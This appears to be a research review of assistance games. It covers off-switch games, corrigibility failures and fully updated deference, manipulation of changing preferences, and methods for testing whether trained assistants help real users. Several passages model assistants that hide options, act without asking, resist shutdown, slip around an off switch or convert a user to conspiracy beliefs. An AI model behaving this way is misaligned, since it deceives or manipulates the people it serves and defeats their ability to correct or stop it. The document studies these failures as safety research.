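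Another reason is to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both with ordinary processors. She has only a weak preference between them, but she cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors, and the assistant will later have to decide that for her. If she simply picks whichever computer looks better, the assistant can make one of the two appear to have graphics processors and learn from her choice whether she wants them.

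The third reason is that people make mistakes. For example, a human has to choose between two settings for a command. One setting is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual with the exact values, or a summary that identifies the better setting but doesn't give its value. Someone who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. If the human is Boltzmann-rational, the average rewards are as follows.

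| Rationality $\beta$ | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 3.997 |

The summary is better whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.77. At $\beta = 1$, a human who reads the summary chooses correctly 98% of the time. The manual sometimes shows that the better setting is worth only 1. When it does, the human chooses correctly 73% of the time, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as harder to understand, but the calculation does not depend on its length.

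The first reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can tell the human everything it has seen. The second disappears if the human can also tell the assistant what she wants. (In theory she could use a code, such as picking the first computer to mean she likes graphics processors, but people are unlikely to do that.) The third can remain even when neither the human nor the assistant has private information.

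What the human knows about the assistant also affects whether a shortened list hides anything. Someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs. Real users seldom know an assistant's policy, so they may well be misled.

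A simulated shopping game shows how much an assistant should hide. Each of five products is worth the sum of two scores between 0 and 1. The human sees one score for each product, the assistant may see the other, and the assistant can hide products. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, which leaves the human no choice. If the human always picks the product with the highest score they can see and the assistant sees no scores, hiding anything lowers the reward. When the assistant sees all five of its scores, a calculation gives an average reward of 1.33 for hiding none, 1.42 for hiding the worst two or three, and 1.33 for hiding four. Hiding more products makes the choice depend more on the assistant's information and less on the human's.

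### Why uncertainty favours an off switch

An assistant with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows how uncertainty about $\theta$ can give the assistant a reason to accept being switched off. In the game, the assistant is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ depends on $\theta$. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

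A human who knows $U$ and makes no mistakes allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, but waiting is worth 0.8 because the human will block the action when it is harmful. The assistant waits for the same reason it asks about cake and pie.

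This works only because the human's decision depends on $U$. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch before a good action as before a bad one, the assistant would gain nothing from leaving the switch exposed. Human mistakes weaken the incentive in the same way. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting in this example is worth $0.8(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4\varepsilon = 0.8 - 1.2\varepsilon$, which is better than acting only if $\varepsilon$ is below one third. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

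They also derive a formula for the case where the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, waiting is better than the best alternative by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_H'(U)\right] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi_H'$ is the slope of $\pi_H$ and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is larger when the assistant is less certain and when the human's decision responds more strongly to $U$. The second is what the pair would lose if the human overruled the assistant at random.

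A designer could strengthen the incentive to leave the off switch alone by making the assistant less certain than the evidence justifies, but this would make the assistant less useful. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, in a related model, that when the human is not fully rational, an assistant will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

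### Repeated rounds and faulty models

The original game lasts one round, and asking the human does not reduce the reward. Freedman and Gleave changed both assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). Suppose the assistant has two possible actions and 100 rounds. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. The assistant concludes that the first action is harmful but the second might be good, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next round. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", removes this particular problem, because an order to switch off then implies that no other action is worthwhile.

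If each question inconveniences the human, the best assistant will sometimes act without asking. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be too annoying to use. Freedman and Gleave regard some of the resulting failures as fairly mild, because the assistant typically pauses or acts cautiously and is unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just rejected.

Errors in the assistant's model can be much worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an assistant that chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign and the assistant values the risky path at $2 + 52\theta$. It then prefers that path whatever the human says and whatever it learns about $\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1, the path is actually worth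 −50. This happens in 5% of all cases and contributes −2.5 to the average, which outweighs the most the human can gain from the other cases.

Adding an off switch to the risky path doesn't help if the assistant can decide whether to obey it. The faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from switching off, so it carries on. If the designer hard-codes obedience, the human can order the safe path and then a shutdown. A working assistant takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky path and then has to stop, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a way around the place where the switch works, the faulty assistant will take it.

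Carey also considers giving the assistant extra reward for accepting shutdown. A large extra reward makes even a working assistant switch itself off. If the extra reward equals what the assistant expects to lose by shutting down, the assistant accepts shutdown when avoiding it carries a small penalty, but resists when avoiding it brings a small gain.

All of Carey's worked cases involve an error in the reward function, but he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. Suppose the assistant's prior in the earlier example rules out the action being harmful. The assistant can then interpret an order to switch off only as a mistake, so if it thinks such mistakes are at all possible, it would rather act at once.

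A wrong model of the human can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant correctly believes that the action has an 80% chance of being good, but assumes that people make the wrong decision 40% of the time when the real rate is 5%. It then values waiting at 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and acting at once at 0.4, so it acts at once, although waiting is actually worth 0.74.

Checks inside the assistant can fail too. The obedience check described earlier makes the assistant follow a person's first few orders and keep obeying if its model explains them badly. Carey imagines an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because the two look the same to it, it concludes that its model predicts the person's choices perfectly and stops deferring. He argues that designers need a small, simple shutdown module whose code they can verify, because a shutdown button is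 meant for cases in which other parts of the system have gone wrong.

Carey and Everitt later proved in *Human Control* (2023) that such an assistant shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows everything the human has observed.

### When each player knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an optimal assistant may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and the model is correct.

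In their main example, a user asks the assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant writes some code, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these rewards:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
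| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. With the old system, running it is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. With the new system, it is worth +2, so the user agrees. The user and assistant together earn 1 on average.

The best assistant runs code for the old system without asking, which earns 1 on average, and asks only about code for the new system. Users with the new system agree and earn 5, while users with the old one refuse and avoid a crash, so asking earns 2.5 on average. Overall, the pair earns 1.75. The user never gets a chance to stop the code for the old system, even when it is the wrong code.

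The pair would do even better, earning 2, if the assistant could tell the user what kind of code it had written, because it could then always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can communicate everything it has seen.

Partial improvements in information or communication can make the best assistant defer to the human less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average reward from 1 to 1.33, but the best assistant then asks less often. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also make it defer less. These policies maximize the reward in the model, so they serve the human well if that reward captures everything the human cares about, but Garber and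 colleagues doubt that it usually will.

### An assistant with nothing left to learn

Even in the original game, the assistant has less reason to defer as it learns. The table shows the earlier example at different levels of confidence, with a good action worth 1 and a bad one −2.

| Belief that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the human makes no mistakes | Human error rate above which acting is better |
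|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

This is the basis for the problem of fully updated deference, an objection raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An assistant that has learned all it can about people's wishes gains nothing more from deferring to them. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related gap in their own model, which assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about the reward. An assistant with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do.

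Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an assistant that considers only three possibilities for what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. The assistant could allow this because people might pursue their own wishes better than it can. But it would do better by its own standard if it resisted, found out which of the three was right, and then made that.

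If the assistant learned the true $\theta$, there would be little need to stop it. The objection therefore matters most when the prior or the human model is wrong, which is also when people most need to be able to intervene. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, one reader argues that human irrationality is mostly not a problem as long as the assistant knows exactly what form it takes.

Alexander quotes several replies from Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and helped develop assistance games. An assistant becomes certain of something terrible only if its prior gives zero probability to what people want. With a broad prior, its belief narrows gradually, and in the meantime it asks permission and acts cautiously. If the reward it learns is 0.1% off, people still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. An assistant that resists shutdown to keep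 observing may still be doing something people object to, such as using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless it is sure that this is harmless, it has a reason to let them decide.

Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops learning when it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of whatever it still considers possible, and he expects that average to be far from what people want under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. A correct rule would produce an assistant that people never needed to stop, but if the rule had a mistake, the assistant still wouldn't let them fix it.

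Alexander concludes that they disagree about whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's point about a 0.1% error holds if the learned reward is that accurate for every outcome. But an assistant could be accurate in ordinary situations and badly wrong in unusual ones, and its plans might lead it into the unusual ones. Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

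One possible response is to make the assistant uncertain about the human model as well as about $\theta$. This covers more of the ways it could be wrong, but the same argument then applies to the larger prior. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead builds deference in directly. His assistant has five separate goals, weighted so that the task reward can never outweigh deference or access to the switch. He proves that this works in the partially observable off-switch game. This approach gives up the idea that deference should follow from the shared reward alone, and it can reduce the reward the assistant earns. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always asked but couldn't describe its code would earn 1 instead of 1.75.

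### People whose wishes change

The basic assistance game also assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed. An assistant trained this way will treat a change of mind as more evidence about the same $\theta$. Suppose it has seen five actions that were each 25 times more likely under one house plan than under another. If the person then switches to the other plan, the assistant must see five equally clear actions in favour of that plan just to return to the belief it started with.

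A harder problem arises if the assistant can affect what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let $\theta$ change from step to step, with probabilities that depend on what the AI does. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates the idea at first, and the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If each step counts according to Bob's wishes at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories for $T$ steps earns

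$$-100 + 100(T - 1) = 100(T - 2),$$

which is positive for any $T$ above 2. The best policy is therefore to convert him.

Scoring the whole episode by Bob's original wishes, as an ordinary assistance game does, prevents this. But if Bob believes in conspiracies at the start, the best policy is to keep him believing in them, and to draw him back if he stops. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original wish persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he rates every step at −10.

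Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts, and find a problem with each.

| What the assistant maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| reward by the person's wishes at each moment | it makes people easier to please |
| reward by their final wishes | their earlier objections count for nothing |
| reward by their original wishes | it keeps them from changing their minds |
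| reward by the wishes they would have had without it | it can't help them improve on those wishes, and may still influence them badly |
| reward at each moment, without altering how their wishes develop | it may be able to do almost nothing |
| only the next step's reward | it ignores long-term harm |
| reward by one set of wishes that the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose that set |
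| improvements over inaction by every set of wishes they could come to have | there may be no such improvements |

They consider the usual form of RLHF similar to the second row, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The last row is their own proposal. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction because his two sets of wishes conflict.

Making the assistant plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. An assistant that looks only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since the benefit comes later. But clickbait increases engagement at once and damages trust later, so only an assistant that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

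Good and bad influence can also have the same mathematical description. A student who dislikes a course at first and is glad of it afterwards can be modelled with exactly the same numbers as Bob. Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the designer knows how people's wishes will change. They argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because choosing between the eight objectives is difficult even with full knowledge. If a simulator lets the assistant influence how $\theta$ changes during an episode, the designer also has to decide which $\theta$ should score each step.

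### What a trained network has actually learned

All these results are about the best possible policy, but deep learning only finds a network that scores well in training. Rohin Shah has said that this is the main reason he doesn't work on assistance games, although he thinks the framework is very good. For the theory's safety arguments to apply, the network would have to keep track of what the person might want and narrow this down by watching them. Training only affects what the network does in the situations it meets, and many networks that reason differently could behave identically there.

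Suppose one network learns to maintain a belief about whether the person wants cake or pie, while another learns to "ask once, then cook whatever they say". Both earn 0.7 in the original game. If a real person says "pie" and then "no, sorry, cake", the first network can weigh the two remarks. The second has no rule for this, and we can't predict what it will do from its training score. The same problem arises if someone orders it to switch off in a situation unlike any in training.

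Alexander also reports Russell's reply to a similar argument, which is that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly, as AlphaZero does with its search. AssistanceZero is such a system, and a designer can inspect the goal predictions its search uses. But those predictions come from a trained network, so they could still be wrong in new situations. The assistant also did just as well without its search. The policy it then used might rely on an internal belief or on a large set of good habits, and it isn't possible to tell which from the building scores.

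Researchers could test whether a network uses a belief about the human's goals to choose its actions. In a small task where the simulated human has no memory, they could construct unfamiliar histories that lead to the same state and the same belief, and check whether the network acts the same way after each. They could also try to read the belief from the network's internal activity, alter that activity to make the network less certain, and see whether it then asks more questions. Calibration alone would be weaker evidence, because a network can predict goals accurately without using the predictions to act.

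The most direct test for shutdown would be to train several assistants to the same score and then order them all to stop in situations none of them has met before. If some obeyed and others didn't, the training score would be a poor guide to whether an assistant defers.

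## Testing whether the assistant helps people

A high training score is also weak evidence that an assistant helps people. The score rises just as much when the assistant exploits a quirk of its human model as when it learns something anyone would welcome. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator. It scored well with that simulator, but participants in their 283-person study didn't prefer it to the untrained model.

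A designer can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They can change the goals first, then the human model, and finally replace the simulated person with a real one.

### The order of the tests

It helps to check first whether the assistant can do the task when it knows the goal. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) has each AI model attempt every task alone with all the facts, then scores that model's teamwork only on the tasks it passed.

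The first test gives the same simulated person new goals, to check that the assistant hasn't just memorized the houses it was trained in. But a good result is only weak evidence that the assistant would help real people, because the model of human behavior is the same as in training.

The next test pairs the assistant with human models it has not trained with. In the cross-test of Minecraft human models, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues later gave to real players reduced the simulated person's work with seven of the eight models, but raised it from 389 actions to 450 with the PPO builder. That builder was the worst at predicting real players, so the failure is less worrying than it would be with a more realistic model. Success with several models is also weaker evidence if the models share faults, and six of these eight came from recordings of the same five people.

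Tests with real people come last because they are expensive and their results are noisy. The earlier tests also make a failure with real people easier to explain. If an assistant works with new goals and new human models but not with people, the designer should suspect that all the models left something out.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New goals | the assistant memorized its training goals | whether it depends on quirks of the human model |
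| New human models | it relies on one model's habits | mistakes that all the models share |
| Real people | the models left out something important | other tasks, other people and rare failures |

### Rare situations

A study with people can easily miss a rare failure. If an assistant fails badly in one session out of a hundred, there is an 85% chance that none of 16 people with one session each will see it. Among 100,000 users with one session each, about 1,000 would see it.

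In early trials for *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested Overcooked agents with people, but differences between players hid the differences between agents. They therefore wrote tests by hand, as programmers do for software. In one, the partner stands still, as if away from the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's work. In another, the partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent should get out of the way. They repeated each test with slightly different starting positions, because small changes can alter what a trained network does.

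None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-programmed planning agent scored 86% on unusual situations and 95% on unusual partners. Training from more varied starting situations improved the test scores but lowered the average reward, so a designer who looked only at the average would have rejected the more robust agent.

Such tests are harder to write when the goal is hidden. Knott and colleagues dropped situations where the right action was unclear, but an assistant that cannot see the plan often faces such situations. A fair test would first have to give the assistant enough evidence. For example, the builder could break three blocks from the same row, and the test could then check that the assistant doesn't put them back.

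### How well simulated users predict real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated users can inflate an assistant's success rate in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes orders and flights for customers. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

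The simulated customers were generally more polite than real people and gave more information at once. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Four models built specially to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions badly, so a simulator that makes the task harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

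An accurate average can also hide large errors. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of the shop tasks from τ-bench so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, close to the simulated average of 50%. But with these participants the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 0%, and only 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

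Luck may explain part of the first difference. The researchers ran each task five times in simulation, and an agent with a one-in-five chance of success on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so new simulated runs would probably have raised the rate.

The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so a single simulated user cannot represent both groups.

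Simulation can still be good at comparing assistants. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested five AI interviewers on three topics, with simulated and real interviewees. Scores from the simulated and real interviews were strongly correlated (0.74 or higher) on 10 of 12 measures. The correlation can be high even if the simulated scores are all too generous, so this result supports using simulation to rank assistants more than to predict how well they will do. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

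### What to measure

A building task offers at least five measures of help, and an unhelpful assistant can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | How an unhelpful assistant can do well |
|---|---|
| Share of the goal completed | it leaves all the work to the person |
| Actions the person takes | it gets in the way, so the person builds less |
| Share of the work done by the assistant | it places many right blocks and many wrong ones |
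| Wrong actions the person has to undo | it does nothing |
| Ratings | it is pleasant to use but saves no effort |

As a made-up example, suppose a house needs 200 blocks and the person always finishes it. Every wrong block is in a space the plan leaves empty, so the person has to break it.

| Assistant | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Blocks the person places | Blocks the person breaks | Person's total |
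|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 150 | 5 | 155 |
| Busy | 120 | 130 | 80 | 130 | 210 |

The busy assistant places 60% of the house and the cautious one only 25%, but the busy one leaves the person with more work than they would have had alone. A fairer measure subtracts the wrong blocks from the right ones, which gives 22.5% for the cautious assistant and −5% for the busy one.

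The share that Laidlaw and colleagues report can fall below zero in this way, and their worst PPO variant scored −14.4%. With that variant, the simulated person took 206 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 62.4% of the house instead of 70.8%. With another variant, the person took 195 actions, but the pair completed 67.9% of the house. Counting only the person's actions would have made this variant look mildly useful.

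Counting actions leaves out the effort of waiting, checking and answering questions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) tested coding agents with 33 people. The agent trained to ask questions did so in 98% of sessions, and the other agents did in 35%. More questions can improve the interaction but can also make it feel like more work. The simulated users in training did not estimate this added effort accurately.

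How often people accept suggestions can also be a misleading measure of whether an assistant helps them. In simulated tests by Ellis and colleagues, programmers accepted very short code suggestions about as often as suggestions from the empowerment-trained assistant, but the short suggestions led to fewer correct programs.

Even an automatic check of the result can fail to match the human judgments it is meant to represent. In the customer-service tasks, a program compared the final database with the expected one. Among conversations that failed this check, people judged 70.6% successful, and among those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. One reason is that the check couldn't distinguish failed requests from those the agent had correctly refused under the shop's rules.

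Ratings capture things that automated measures miss, but people can be wrong about how much help they get. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes an older experiment in which 24 participants preferred to have the code assistant Copilot, although those using it were only about as fast and successful as those without it. They tended to underestimate the work of fixing its code.

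METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 20% slower, although the programmers had expected to save time (Rogelberg, 2026). METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the programmers who gain most from AI stay away, the measured benefit will be smaller than the real one.

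### The Minecraft assistants in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others, modelled on common ways to build AI assistants. For the first, which they call the pretrained assistant, they had their best clone of human players build houses in 10,000 simulated episodes. They then removed the plans from this data and trained a network to predict the builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs.

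A setting called temperature made this assistant act mainly when it was confident. The temperature was 0.3, so the program raised each action's probability to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the network gives doing nothing a probability of 20% and spreads the other 80% evenly over 40 possible blocks, the adjusted probability of doing nothing is 98%.

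For the second, they continued training the pretrained network on recordings of an expert player helping other people build. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also the first stage of RLHF. They tested 540 combinations of training settings for 100 episodes each and retested the best 20 for 1,000, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain a poor result. But they had only nine recorded episodes with the expert, while the assistance-trained policy had millions of steps of simulated practice, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

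All three assistants then helped a simulated person, the piKL model of all 18 recordings, to build houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's actions | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

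The assistance-trained policy cut the person's actions by 27%, a reduction far larger than the margin of error of 11 actions. The difference in completion is too small to be sure of. The policy had the advantage of having trained with this same human model, but that is probably not the main reason for its success, since it also helped most of the other human models in the cross-test.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run a full RLHF baseline. RLHF normally has no second player, and in Minecraft people would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are usually movements. It is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than moving up. The researchers also point out that fine-tuned language models can often come close to RLHF-trained ones. People could perhaps have compared longer stretches of play instead of single actions. Without an RLHF baseline, the comparison shows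 an advantage over imitating an expert helper, but not over RLHF.

### The study with real players

Sixteen people took part in Laidlaw and colleagues' human study. Each built a different house from the test set five times. The first round was practice, without help. In the other four, they built the house once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with the assistance-trained one and once with an expert human player. Only the participant saw the plan, which appeared as a transparent blueprint in the game, and neither the AI assistants nor the expert had seen the house.

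People probably get faster each time they build the same house. If every repetition saved eight actions, a condition that always came last would look 24 actions better than one that always came first. To prevent this, the researchers put each condition in each position equally often. This cannot remove every effect of order, since someone who has just worked with the expert may be harder to please in the next round. The researchers also didn't tell participants anything about the assistants, including whether they differed.

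After each round with an assistant, participants rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the expert's actions | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

Laidlaw and colleagues say in one place that their assistant was rated "nearly as helpful" as the expert, and in another that it leaves a "sizeable gap". The second description fits these ratings better.

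The researchers also counted the blocks each participant placed or broke, and divided by the number the same person needed when building alone, so that large and small houses could be compared. People took significantly fewer actions with the assistance-trained assistant than alone (p < 0.05). The researchers tested only for a reduction (a one-sided test), which makes significance easier to reach. This result supports some reduction, but the 27% figure comes from simulation and may not hold for people.

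Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections, but said the fine-tuned assistant was no help at all. These comments are encouraging because the theory predicts that the assistant will learn from corrections. But an assistant can show that it learns from corrections only after making a mistake, and an assistant that built the wall correctly the first time might have impressed people less while saving them more work.

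Sixteen people is a small sample, house-building is only one task, and the expert's rating reflects the skill of one player. People also did better with a trained assistant than alone in Woodward, Finn and Hausman's collecting game, which gives the result some support.

The study's most important limitation may be that participants followed a blueprint. This lets the researchers measure progress exactly, but it also gives participants a complete and fixed goal, as the theory assumes. When people design their own houses, their goals may be incomplete and may change as they build. The players whose recordings shaped the human model also followed a blueprint, so the study tested the assistant under conditions much like those it was trained for. Researchers could instead let people design as they build and treat the finished house as the goal, although the assistant might then have influenced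 the design.

### A checklist for claims of helpfulness

These questions apply to any claim that an assistant trained with hidden goals helps people.

1. **How well do people do without it?** The comparison should include people working alone, and preferably a simple rival such as a fixed rule.
2. **Did the rivals have a fair chance?** Check how much data, tuning and computation each one received.
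3. **How new were the test goals?** New houses from the same collection are a weaker test than bridges.
4. **Who played the human?** A simulator from a separate source is better evidence than the one used in training, and real people are better still.
5. **Which people took part, and who refused or dropped out?** Look for results by group as well as the average.
6. **Did people bring their own goals?** An assigned goal makes scoring easier but removes the work of deciding what to want.
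7. **Do completion, effort and corrections all point the same way?** If the report gives only one, the others may have got worse.
8. **Who judged success?** A judge that also supplied the training reward may favour whatever the assistant learned to produce.
9. **How large was the benefit to people, and how uncertain is it?** Statistical significance alone doesn't answer this, and neither does a percentage from simulation.
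10. **Did anyone look for rare failures?** Useful tests include a person who stops working, changes their mind or orders the assistant to stop.
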